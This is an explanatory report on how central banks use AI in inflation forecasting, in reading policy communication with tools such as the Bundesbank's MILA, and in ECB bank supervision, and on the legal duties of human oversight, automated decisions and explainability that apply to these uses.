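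These warnings were useful, but the errors were fairly ordinary. Both misses were about 0.2 percentage points, and the official projections of core inflation three months ahead had a typical error of 0.22 points in the test by Lenza and colleagues. Two correct warnings are also a small sample, since coin tosses would get both directions right one time in four. Another reason for some caution is that, in the same test, the forest's probabilities were less reliable for core inflation than for headline inflation, which covers all consumer prices.

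Timing also complicates the comparison. For the first quarter of 2025, economists ran the model on 17 October and 29 November 2024 and again on 28 January 2025. The official projection used information available on 29 November, so the last run had two months of news that the forecasters lacked. A warning that appears only in the last run can still help the council, but it is not evidence that the model would have beaten the staff with the same information.

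Staff could reasonably have raised the projection, kept it and described the risks as tilted upwards, or set the warnings aside because they knew of something the data did not include. Arce and colleagues write that the model made a tangible difference in interpreting conflicting indicators, but they do not report which response staff chose in either quarter.

The published projections remained low in the model's range or below it, so staff had not simply adopted its central forecast. This may have been sensible, because the ECB targets inflation over the medium term and a small miss in one quarter may not matter for rates. The ECB reported that in December 2025 the council left rates unchanged and staff raised their inflation projection for 2026, mainly because they expected services inflation to fall more slowly. Both steps are consistent with a warning that inflation could exceed the projections,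 but staff could also have made the same revision from the ordinary data.

At least some of the model's results reached a voting member. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) reproduces a chart from an October 2024 speech by Philip Lane, a member of the Executive Board. The chart shows the model's forecasts beside the staff projections, private forecasts and inflation rates implied by market prices. This is a good way to present a model to people who did not build it, because they can see where it disagrees with the staff and ask why.

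Arce and colleagues mention an ECB survey in which staff give their own numerical assessment of the risks. If staff answered it before and after seeing the model's range, the difference would measure the model's influence on them. If they also wrote a short reason for each departure from the model, auditors could check those reasons against later inflation.

### Does human judgement make the forecasts worse?

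An economist who adjusts a model's forecast may be using information the model lacks. She may also be overreacting to last quarter's forecast error, or avoiding a number that would surprise the committee. If such adjustments make forecasts less accurate on average, human review makes policy less well informed.

The best evidence for this worry in the ECB's research comes from short-horizon forecasts. Lenza and colleagues compared the forest with the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants combine models with judgement. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the actual outcome, so lower is better. For headline inflation in the current year, the forest scored 0.56 in the first quarter and 0.08 in the fourth, while the professionals scored 0.61 and 0.21. The forest achieved these scores without information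 about announced tax changes or other coming events.

The gap may make the professionals' judgement look worse than it was. They used the data available at the time, while the forest model used later revisions of those data. The survey also asks for probabilities within preset ranges, which makes it harder to express a very precise forecast late in the year.

*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate the persistent part of US inflation from 122 indicators. In early 2021, when professional forecasters expected inflation of 3% or less, the network's forward-looking measure already pointed to a lasting increase. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model month by month, which limits its use of later data. Even so, a researcher who designs a model after an inflation surge has an advantage over the forecasters of 2021, because the researcher knows which episode the model should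 catch.

The comparison with the ECB's official projections, which also combine models with judgement, is more favourable to people. The table shows root mean squared errors from 2002 to 2022, in percentage points. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses.

| Months ahead | Headline inflation: forest | Headline inflation: official projections | Core inflation: forest | Core inflation: official projections |
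|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

At six months, the forest and the official forecasts are almost equally accurate. At twelve months, which is closer to the horizon that matters for interest rates, the forest's errors are about a fifth larger for both measures. The official forecasters also did clearly better on headline inflation three months ahead, perhaps because they knew about coming changes in energy prices or taxes. So the results do not support replacing the official process with the forest.

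The official projections' better results do not prove that judgement helped, because those projections also use different models from the forest model, and that could account for the results. To isolate the effect of judgement, researchers would need the official forecasts from before and after the adjustments.

Lenza and colleagues offer an indirect clue about what judgement contributes. They measured how far the forest's median forecast and the official projection each departed from the combined linear models. The two gaps had a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months and about 0.3 at longer horizons. Because the ECB's other models are mostly linear, Lenza and colleagues suggest that experts have been adding by hand some of the non-linear effects that the forest finds. For example, experts may have given inflation expectations more weight once these passed a certain level.

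This is plausible, but part of the correlation probably comes from how the gaps are calculated. Both are measured from the same linear forecast, so if that forecast is too low in some quarter, both gaps rise. This could produce correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 even if the experts' judgement had nothing in common with the forest.

If the suggestion is right, it affects which adjustments staff should still make. Arce and colleagues expect that models like the forest may reduce the need for judgement that only makes up for the limits of traditional models. Staff would still need to use their knowledge of events outside the data, such as a planned tax increase or the start of a war. A sensible rule would be for forecasting staff to identify which of these reasons lies behind each adjustment, and to require more evidence for those that make up for model limits, since a model can now do some of that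 work. The ECB could test this rule by storing both versions of each forecast, but with four projection rounds a year it would need about five years to collect twenty comparisons.

### MILA and the language of central banks

AI also helps economists study what central banks say. Investors read each statement for signs of a "hawkish" stance, which favours tighter policy, or a "dovish" one, which favours looser policy. An economist preparing for a policy meeting may therefore want to know whether the last statement sounded more hawkish than the one before.

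Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, built the Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent (MILA) to analyse monetary policy communication. The Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that MILA classifies individual sentences, taking the economic context into account. Context matters because it can change what the same words signal. For example, "We will keep rates where they are" sounds hawkish if inflation is falling and investors expect a cut, but dovish if inflation is climbing.

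According to Banking Frontiers' *Deutsche Bundesbank launches MILA*, MILA first works out the inflation context, then uses it as background to classify each sentence, and justifies every label. Bundesbank experts can review and query the results sentence by sentence, which makes a wrong label much easier to find than an error in a single score for a whole speech. But if MILA gets the context wrong, many labels may shift in the same direction, and a reviewer who checks a few sentences against MILA's own account of the context could miss this.

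Older methods required people to label large numbers of sentences to train a model. *Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent (MILA)*, by Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues (2025), presents a general-purpose language model with carefully written instructions as a way to avoid labelling so many. Geiger and colleagues found that MILA was highly accurate and strongly consistent, even though language models can answer the same question differently each time. The Bundesbank still needs labelled sentences to test the model.

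### How can economists check a language model's labels?

The basic check is to have people label a sample of sentences without seeing the model's answers, then compare their labels with the model's. The sample must be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. If a model labels 84 of 100 sentences correctly, its true accuracy could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. At least two people should label each sentence, because economists also disagree about what counts as hawkish, and how often their labels match roughly limits how often the model's labels can be expected to match theirs.

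The choice of test can greatly change the result, as a BIS project on central-bank language models shows. Researchers retrained two older open-source models, BERT and RoBERTa, on thousands of central-bank speeches and research papers. In one test, the model had to fill in a word hidden from a central-bank text. The BIS reported to the G20 in October 2025 that retraining raised accuracy on monetary terms from roughly 50–60% to about 90%.

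The gain was much smaller in classifying monetary policy stance, the task that matters more for policy analysis. *Enhancing Central Bank Communication* (Gambacorta, 2024) reported that the best retrained model was correct 84% of the time, compared with 81% for the original RoBERTa. The retrained versions of BERT did not clearly improve. A model can learn the vocabulary of central banking very well and still often misclassify what a sentence implies for interest rates.

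At 84% accuracy, a model would mislabel about eight sentences in a 50-sentence statement. If the errors are random, some hawkish mistakes will offset dovish ones in an overall score, but errors accumulate if the model regularly misreads one kind of sentence, such as a conditional promise to raise rates. Economists should therefore check which sentences were mislabelled as well as how many. These figures come from older, smaller models, so they cannot replace a test of MILA or a current chatbot.

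As another check, an economist gives the model the same text several times and counts how often a label changes. Labels that change are good candidates for human review, but stable ones are easier to overrate, because a model can misread a sentence the same way every time.

A third problem is that a language model applied to past documents may have been trained on text written after them. Suppose economists ask a model whether a speech from spring 2021 signalled higher inflation. If its training text includes articles about the surge of 2022, its answer may reflect what happened later. Tests on old speeches would then overstate how well the model will read new ones.

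Lenza and colleagues largely avoided this by training the inflation forest first on data up to the end of 2001, making forecasts, then adding three months of data and repeating the process, so no forecast used later inflation data. Few central banks could afford to retrain a large language model for every quarter since 2001. They can instead test a model on texts published after its training data ends, or remove names and dates from older texts and see whether its answers change. If accuracy drops sharply on the new texts, the model was probably relying on memory for the older ones.

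Summaries need a different test because there is no single correct label. For a briefing based on interviews with companies, an economist can check each claim against the interviews. Before she opens the summary, she should also read some interviews in full and list what she would include, so that she can catch omissions.

### Drafts and deadlines

The BIS group of risk managers from the Americas advises central banks to treat the results of generative AI as drafts that people must review and discuss, and to set up procedures for subject experts to validate them. It notes that existing procedures will often not include this review. It also recommends labelling work that uses generative tools.

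This is stricter than ordinary proofreading because it calls for an expert. A press officer can improve the wording of an AI-written paragraph on wages, but may not notice that it confuses negotiated wages with total pay. People who handle the text later can see from the label that a machine wrote the first version.

This rule is hardest to follow when deadlines are tight. The group's proposed ban on skipping review because of urgency covers published documents, so it does not apply to a confidential briefing for a rate-setting committee. The drafts rule still covers any generative AI results in such a briefing, because it applies wherever staff use them.

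Rate-setting committees meet on dates fixed long in advance. Suppose new inflation figures arrive the day before a meeting and a language model summarizes them in seconds, but the wage expert who would review the summary is away. The staff can find another expert, use a text that a person wrote, or give the committee the figures without a summary. A central bank that wants its ban on unreviewed AI summaries to hold under pressure should choose one of these fallbacks beforehand, because the finished summary will be the easiest thing to send.

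### Why officials do not want AI to set interest rates

Central bankers who welcome AI in forecasting do not want it to make the interest-rate decision. At a BIS briefing in June 2024, Cecilia Skingsley, then head of the BIS Innovation Hub, said new algorithms would lead to better decisions (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). But she could not see a future in which AI sets interest rates. "We like to hold humans accountable," she said (BusinessLIVE, *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’*, 2024).

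Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's economic adviser, called the idea that AI might replace central bankers "a little bit far-fetched" because judgement involves more than finding patterns in large amounts of data, Nordot reported. Chia Der Jiun, head of Singapore's central bank, said AI could not yet replace human judgement about the path of inflation, according to Asia Financial.

Chia's objection concerns what AI could do in 2024, so it would be weaker if a model forecast inflation more accurately than officials for several years. Skingsley's objection would still apply even if a model's forecasts were perfect, because a model cannot appear before a parliament, explain its choice and be dismissed from office.

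A forecast does not determine the right interest rate, because someone must also decide how quickly to bring inflation down and how many lost jobs to accept in the process. Supporters of automated rates could answer that people often use this discretion badly, for example by delaying an unpopular increase or defending an old forecast for too long, while a machine would apply the same standards every time. This is a reasonable argument for showing the committee a model's recommendation, but a weaker one for removing the committee.

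People would have to give an automated system those preferences in advance, so they would still be making the choice, but for years of decisions at once and for conditions they could not foresee. A committee that votes every few weeks can change its mind when a pandemic begins or a war cuts off gas supplies.

A committee could meet Skingsley's condition even if it followed a model's recommendation at every meeting, because it would still be legally accountable for the rate. A parliament could find out whether the members were exercising any judgement by asking them when they last departed from the recommendation and why.

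## Who decides when AI helps to supervise a bank?

A bank that receives a supervisory order can challenge it in court, so the law specifies who may issue one and how. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and assigns each one a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff. The team gathers documents and data, looks for concerns and proposes a rating from 1 (lowest risk) to 4. If it finds a serious problem, it drafts a measure, such as an order to hold more capital. The bank can normally comment before the ECB adopts a decision against it.

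The ECB uses AI mainly in the early steps. Machado (2025) described its main tools in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, a speech he gave in Lisbon that October. The table shows where these tools and two from the Bank of England fit.

| Step | Tools | What they produce | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather documents and data | ECB: Athena, Agora. Bank of England: document extraction, plausibility checks | Search results, summaries, combined data sets, extracted facts, warnings about doubtful figures | The supervisor, who decides what to read in full, or the analyst, who asks the bank about a figure |
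| Find a concern | ECB: Delphi, Navi | A dashboard of emerging risks, diagrams of ownership and funding | The supervisory team, which decides whether to investigate |
| Rate the bank | Machado named none | | The team, which proposes a rating |
| Draft a measure | ECB: Medusa | Related documents, statistics and reports on findings and measures | Inspectors and supervisors, who decide what to demand |
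| Hear the bank | Machado named none | | The team, which must consider the bank's comments |
| Adopt the decision | Machado named none | | The ECB's decision-making bodies |

### From Athena to Medusa

Athena searches millions of pages of supervisory documents, summarises them and shows its sources. A supervisor who asks about a bank's commercial-property lending might receive a paragraph and links to five passages. She decides what to do about the lending, but she starts by reading the passages Athena selected.

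Agora is a data lake, a single store for data that supervisors used to copy from one system to another. PostTrade 360 reported from an earlier talk by Elizabeth McCaul, then an ECB supervisor, that Agora's users needed some knowledge of programming. According to Machado, they will soon be able to ask it questions in plain English. More supervisors will then be able to use the data, but many of them won't be able to read the database query behind an answer. If the query leaves out a foreign subsidiary, the total may still look reasonable.

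Delphi combines market indicators with information from social media to give early warning of risks at each bank. The team has to find out whether a burst of worried posts is a baseless rumour or the first sign of a run. Navi maps ownership and funding links between companies, so a supervisor can see, for example, that three apparently separate borrowers have the same owner.

Medusa serves people who work on findings (faults that inspectors have identified) and measures (what banks must do to correct them). In September 2026, iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reported that ECB supervisors were turning to AI to compare findings and measures across banks. Such comparisons help the ECB treat similar banks alike, but they could also repeat old mistakes. If supervisors have been too lenient about a fault for years, a new measure that matches the earlier ones will also be too lenient.

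The ECB uses another tool, Heimdall, in a separate procedure to check whether people are fit to run a bank. Heimdall translates the questionnaires that banks submit, where needed, and highlights passages for a supervisor. Machado stressed that Heimdall does not make the decision, but a supervisor with forty questionnaires to clear will probably read the highlighted passages more closely than the rest.

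The Bank of England's tools do similar preparatory work. One extracts facts from firms' documents, and the plausibility model flags unusual figures. If Harbour's reported arrears fell by 90% in a quarter, the model should produce a warning, and an analyst would have to find out whether Harbour had sold the loans, changed its definition of arrears or made a typing error. A wrong figure that looked normal would produce no warning, so nobody would be prompted to investigate it.

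Neither McCaul nor Machado described a tool that rates a bank. The closest is GABI, which McCaul said generates and improves large numbers of regression models. Economists could use such models to inform a rating. Other authorities have gone further, including the Federal Reserve Board, which has a risk-rating model for community banks. Resch, in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, mentions tools that predict unpaid loans in Namibia and assess how company boards function in India. The Indian tool is close to the scoring of directors, which the invented committee in Harbour's case banned.

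### The risks Machado named

Of the five risks Machado named, inaccurate output is the most relevant to human review. To limit it, the ECB ties its systems to authoritative sources and wants the evidence to be one click away. Machado said that for "any material output that affects banks", human understanding and judgement should be at the centre, and a person should be more than "in the loop".

Machado did not say who decides what counts as "material". A letter to a bank is clearly material. But an Athena summary that a supervisor reads before deciding whether to write that letter has no direct effect on the bank, so a team could reasonably treat it as preparation and check it less carefully.

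The ECB uses training and a culture of mutual challenge to try to prevent a loss of skills. It does not want opaque models to make public-interest judgements. It is also strengthening its monitoring and incident response to protect against cyberattacks.

The fifth risk is that AI ends up assessing AI. Banks increasingly use it to draft their submissions to the ECB, and supervisors increasingly use it to read them. Suppose Harbour's staff ask a chatbot to improve a report on their weak controls, and it replaces "we have not tested this" with "testing is in progress". Even an accurate summary by the ECB's tool could then mislead the supervisor. Machado's countermeasures are to sample raw data, compare a bank's account with independent indicators and question anything that looks too neat. These are sensible because they bypass the text that both AI tools have handled, but he gave no figures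 for how much raw data supervisors sample.

According to Machado, the ECB's internal risk assessment applies even to prototypes in its Virtual Lab, a shared online workspace for supervisors and data scientists. Approval therefore comes before a team has spent months on a tool and become reluctant to give it up. He did not report how many proposals had failed.

*Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, February 2026) is about commercial banks' adoption of AI, so the Lisbon speech is the better guide to the ECB's own tools.

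### Who may adopt a decision?

Under the 2013 regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, its Supervisory Board prepares complete draft decisions. The board has a chair, a vice-chair, and representatives of the ECB and the national supervisors. Each draft goes to the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, and takes effect unless the council objects within a set period of at most ten working days. The ECB may delegate routine decisions to senior managers, including many on whether a person is fit to run a bank, but neither an AI tool nor a supervisory team has the power to adopt an ECB decision.

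The Supervisory Board has to approve the draft, like a human in the loop. The Governing Council is closer to a human on the loop, since the decision goes ahead if the Council does nothing. Both bodies depend on a file that others have prepared, as did the managers who cleared the letter to Harbour.

The bank may be better able to spot some errors. The ECB must normally let a bank comment before adopting a decision against it, and may base the decision only on objections on which the bank could comment. It must also give reasons. If the ECB wrongly accused Harbour of approving a higher lending limit, Harbour could send the minutes and point to the relevant sentence.

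But a bank has little reason to report an error in its favour. If Athena's summary missed the risk officer's objection, Harbour would not point this out to the ECB. The hearing therefore protects banks from false accusations much better than it protects depositors from problems the ECB has missed.

In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Committee and its delegates hold supervisory powers over banks. For formal notices, such as those imposing penalties, the Financial Services and Markets Act generally requires at least one decision-maker who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. That person may still rely on the same AI summary as the investigators.

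### Does the AI Act require human oversight of these tools?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so monitoring by a human on the loop could satisfy it.

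The Act applies to EU institutions that use AI, including the ECB, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, policing or assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. Bank supervision is not on the list. In Machado's view, most of the ECB's uses, which he described as search, classification, translation and analytical assistance, fall outside the highest risk categories. He added that they still need good governance and that the ECB is aligning its practices with the Act.

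Heimdall is the hardest case because it concerns individuals. The Act's employment category includes systems for evaluating job candidates, and a person who fails the ECB's assessment may lose a seat on a bank's board. But the bank does the recruiting, and the ECB only checks the result. The Act also exempts systems in listed areas if they do no more than prepare an assessment and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. If a court decided that the employment category applied, a tool that translates and highlights passages would probably still be exempt, but a later version that ranked candidates by their likely suitability probably would not.

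Article 14 is therefore unlikely to bind the ECB for most of its current supervisory tools, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It does not bind the Bank of England's domestic work, since the UK has left the EU. Both banks could still use the article's list of abilities as a test before approving a tool, for example by checking whether a supervisor can switch off Heimdall's highlighting when reading a questionnaire.

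### When does a score become the decision?

The EU Court of Justice gave a stricter answer to a related question in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to score how likely someone is to repay a debt. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused a loan after receiving such information from SCHUFA. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. On the usual view, SCHUFA only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

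The court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

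This judgment applies to banks only by analogy, because the rule protects natural persons. Suppose a model gives Harbour a poor risk score, and supervisors order an inspection of nearly every bank that gets one. By the court's reasoning, the score is in effect the decision to inspect, even though a person signed the order. But Harbour has protections that the loan applicant lacked, including a hearing and access to the file before an adverse decision, so the gap in protection that worried the judges is smaller.

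The analogy with SCHUFA is much closer for people who want to run a bank. EU institutions follow their own data protection regulation, which contains a nearly identical rule on automated decisions. According to Machado, Heimdall does not produce a score. If it began producing one and supervisors almost always followed it, a rejected candidate could rely directly on the SCHUFA reasoning.

An older judgment, *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), may be more useful to banks. The European Commission had refused to let a university import an electron microscope duty-free. It had relied on a group of experts whose opinions it always followed because it had no other information on such equipment. The court held that the Commission had to examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, and had failed to do so because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge.

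The affected party was a university, so the duty of careful examination covers organisations as well as individuals. A bank could argue that supervisors make the Commission's mistake if they always follow a tool without other information or evidence that the tool suits the task. No court appears to have considered this argument in a case about a supervisory AI tool. The ECB would presumably answer that its teams have plenty of other information, which would be persuasive if the file showed that someone had used that information.

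A central bank could prepare for both kinds of challenge by recording how often supervisors depart from a tool's suggestion. A low rate may mean that they follow the tool blindly, or only that it is usually right. It would be more worrying if they followed the tool even when the file contained strong evidence against its suggestion.

### How many supervisors have rules for AI?

Resch reports that 67% of supervisory agencies are "deploying, piloting or exploring" AI and that 37% have no formal governance or ethical framework for it. The figures come from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025. Suptech, short for supervisory technology, is technology that financial supervisors use in their own work. According to Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, 148 authorities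 from 105 countries took part in that year's survey.

The 67% includes authorities that are only exploring AI. The following breakdown for generative AI, from an article for S&P Global by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, shows how much difference this can make.

| Stage of generative AI | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Not yet applicable to their work | 36% |
| Initial exploration | 30% |
| Pilot programmes | 16% |
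| Limited deployment | 16% |
| Sustained deployment with continuous improvement | 2% |

Only 18% had deployed generative AI at all, and 2% of 148 authorities is about three.

*American Banker*, which published Resch's article, put a short summary above it stating that 67% of agencies "use AI". According to a note below, AI generated the summary and editors reviewed it. The editors had a source of about a thousand words directly underneath, and the distinction between exploring AI and using it still disappeared. People can make the same kind of slip. In the main text of CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in developing ones use suptech of any kind. The executive summary gives the same percentages for "AI-powered" suptech. (CGAP is a partnership that promotes access to financial services.)

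Resch asks how so many authorities can be adopting AI without ethical guidelines, but the 37% that lacked a framework may include some that do not use AI and so may have little need for one. If all of the 33% that were not exploring AI lacked a framework, only 4% of the sample would have been working on AI without one. If none of them did, the figure would be the full 37%. To find the true number, researchers would need to publish the answers to the two questions together.

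Only 3% of authorities had written a framework specifically for suptech, 5% published reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions, 6% carried out regular ethical audits and 12% required developers and users to be trained in ethical AI principles. Even if half of the authorities had no use for such measures, most of the others would still lack them.

The sample includes securities and other financial regulators as well as central banks, and CGAP says 120 of the surveyed authorities came from emerging and developing economies. The averages therefore show little about the ECB or the Bank of England. The makeup of the sample may also help explain why sustained use looks so rare here, while about three-quarters of the institutions in Central Banking's 2026 benchmark used AI for supervision. The people who publicise the results also have a stake in the subject. Resch works at the Cambridge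 SupTech Lab (Wellington and Resch, 2025, *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*), and Digital Transformation Solutions contributed to the S&P Global article.

The international association of securities commissions published a newer survey in June 2026. Structured Retail Products reported that it covers 49 jurisdictions, but it concerns securities regulation.

### What if the supervisor never sees the problem?

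People review proposals at formal gates, but when an AI tool ranks a bank as safe, there may be no proposal to review. Suppose a central bank supervises 100 banks and can inspect ten of them in a year. Five have serious problems. A model ranks all 100 by risk and places four of the five in the top ten. Supervisors inspect those ten, find the four and reasonably conclude that the model works well. The fifth is ranked sixtieth and isn't inspected, but nobody made a decision to skip it that a manager could check.

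The record of inspections would also make the model look better than it is. Since supervisors visit only highly ranked banks, they find problems only there. If the central bank retrains the model on those results, the model may rate the banks that nobody visited as even safer.

Some supervisors already use tools that guide attention in this way. Fernández and colleagues describe an unnamed central bank whose AI agent identifies high-risk categories at supervised firms and suggests what analysts should do next. The agent cut the time for a review from a week to less than a day and raised issues that people might have missed. They do not report how often it missed issues that people would have caught. France's banking and insurance supervisor uses a tool called Veridic to rank life insurance products by complexity, which helps it decide where to look.

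Current reforms may increase the influence of such rankings. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for finance ministers in November, describes digital tools as an important way to make supervision more efficient and risk-based. Risk-based supervision means spending more time where the danger seems greatest, so it depends on judging this well early on. The ECB is also giving its supervisory teams more freedom to focus on each bank's most important risks. This discretion makes it easier for a team to ignore a bad ranking, but it also lets the team follow one without having to explain why it left other risks alone.

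Supervisors have some protection against this. Sampling raw data and consulting independent indicators, as Machado advises, can reveal what a tool has left out, if the supervisor chooses the sample without the tool's help. According to Resch, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires an independent evaluation of every AI use before deployment. An evaluator could use past cases to test how many known problems a tool would have missed, though this would be weaker evidence of how well it detects new kinds of problem.

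Random checks are useful for documents because there are so many of them. If a supervisor reads n randomly chosen documents in full and finds that the tool missed nothing important, the true rate of misses, p, could still be above zero. The highest rate that fits this result at the usual 95% confidence level solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If supervisors check 60 documents and find that the tool missed nothing important, it could still be missing something important in up to one document in 20. They would need about 300 such documents to lower that limit to 1%. One person cannot do this every quarter, but a department could share the work and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

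Random checks work badly for banks because a central bank can make so few of them. If the central bank in the example gave two of its ten inspections to banks chosen at random from the 92 outside the top eight, it would have only about a 2% chance of visiting the bank ranked sixtieth. It would be better to inspect every bank in full once every few years, whatever its rank. The central bank could also ask each team to name its main worry about a bank before seeing the model's ranking, and then look into the cases where the two differ.

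All these checks take time. Machado wants supervisors to use the hours that AI saves to challenge analyses and conclusions. That will depend on their managers, who could instead assign each supervisor more banks.

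## What must be explained, to whom, and can the available methods explain it?

A supervisor who wants to challenge an AI tool's conclusion needs to know what it is based on. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give her reasons for the output that are both true and usable. An explanation often has only one of these qualities. Nobody can use a full record of a model's calculations, even though it is true, and a fluent paragraph that is easy to use may be false.

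Official definitions of explainability differ mainly in who the explanation is for. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, collects several. US regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which suits an engineer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD wants the people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about, which a central bank could fail to achieve even if it met the US definition.

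### Four audiences

| Audience | What they ask | What would answer them | What they may get instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst or supervisor | Why did the tool give this output? | The inputs or passages behind it, and what would have changed it | A general description of the model |
| Policymaker | What drives the forecast, and how sure is it? | A few main drivers, a range, and the model's record in similar conditions | One number and a colourful chart |
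| Supervised bank or court | Which facts and rules justify this decision? | Findings that the bank can check against its own records, and the legal basis | A risk score |
| Public or parliament | Where does the central bank use AI, does it work, and who answers for it? | A list of important uses, test results and a responsible official | An assurance that people remain in control |

Specialists distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. Ines needs a local explanation when a summary of Harbour's papers looks odd, while the committee that approved her tool needed a global one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that most existing rules on model risk do not distinguish between audiences, so a bank or central bank can produce one long technical document and treat it as enough for every audience.

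Adding detail to an explanation does not always help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Any explanation of a large model that a person can understand must therefore omit most of the model, and somebody has to choose what to omit.

Policymakers also need to know whether a forecast is reliable, but explanation tools often show only what drove it, for example that wages pushed it up. The ECB's inflation model gives a range that indicates how reliable its forecast is, but does not identify the drivers. A committee member needs both the drivers and the range, ideally on the same page.

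A parliament needs enough information to hold the governor to account, such as how often a tool was wrong and who decided to keep using it. It rarely needs to know how a model works inside. Disclosure alone can fail to provide enough information for accountability. The Federal Reserve Board's public inventory, for example, lists AI tools but not how accurate they are.

### The duty to give reasons

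EU law requires the ECB to explain its decisions to the banks it supervises. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to good administration, which includes a duty on EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The ECB's supervisory rules more specifically require each decision to come with a statement of the material facts and legal reasons behind it.

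Banks do go to court over the duty to state reasons. In 2022 it was among the issues in two judgments that the EU's General Court gave on the same day, one on the ECB's withdrawal of the licence of PNB Banka, a Latvian bank, and the other on an on-site inspection. So the duty can matter at an early step, when the ECB decides to send inspectors, as well as at the last, when it withdraws a licence.

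A bank's right to comment before a supervisory decision has an exception. *Article 22 Due process for adopting supervisory decisions* (2013), part of the regulation that made the ECB a supervisor, lets the ECB adopt a provisional decision first and hear the bank afterwards if delay could seriously damage the financial system. A decision based on an error in an AI summary could then take effect before the bank could point out the error. The reasons would therefore have to be right the first time, even though the people writing them would have less time than usual to check them.

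None of these provisions mentions AI. They require the ECB to give reasons for its decisions. EU courts ask whether those reasons allow the bank to understand the decision and the judges to review it, which is a separate question from whether the reasons are correct.

### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria added

The law on automated decisions about individuals goes further. The SCHUFA judgment settled when a credit score counts as an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment did not determine how much a person may learn about the logic behind the score. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) took up that question in a case about a phone contract.

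In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

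The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, a court may ask to see it and decide how much to pass on. The purpose is to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

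This standard is demanding because it requires an explanation to be both true and usable. "We weighted everything equally" is easy to understand, but it fails if the profile was calculated another way. The expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after. The CJEU asked for a simpler explanation, which is easier for the customer to read but may leave her less able to check whether it is correct.

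The judgment interprets only a right that individuals have over their personal data, and it concerns automated decisions. Harbour Bank could not invoke it against a supervisory order that a person had genuinely decided on. A candidate for Harbour's board would have a stronger case under the parallel rules for EU institutions, but only if a tool's output had in effect decided the outcome.

### A good reason that leaves out the model

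Suppose a model gives Harbour a high risk score. A supervisor sees the score, looks through the file for problems and finds that loan arrears are rising and that the bank's reserves against losses are thin. She proposes a higher capital requirement in a letter that cites those two facts but does not mention the score. The facts are true, Harbour can dispute them, and a court can review them.

This would probably satisfy the duty to give reasons, but it may not describe how the decision came about. Perhaps ten other banks also have rising arrears and thin reserves, and the supervisor never checked because the model scored those banks as safe. If the model scored Harbour highly because of a data error, Harbour cannot correct the error because it doesn't know the score exists.

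The argument that Harbour has suffered no injustice seems right for clear breaches of a rule. Harbour's arrears really are rising, and supervisors have always followed hunches and tips that do not appear in the final letter. The argument is less convincing where the supervisor has discretion, such as over how much extra capital to demand, because the score may have influenced the amount as well as the choice of bank.

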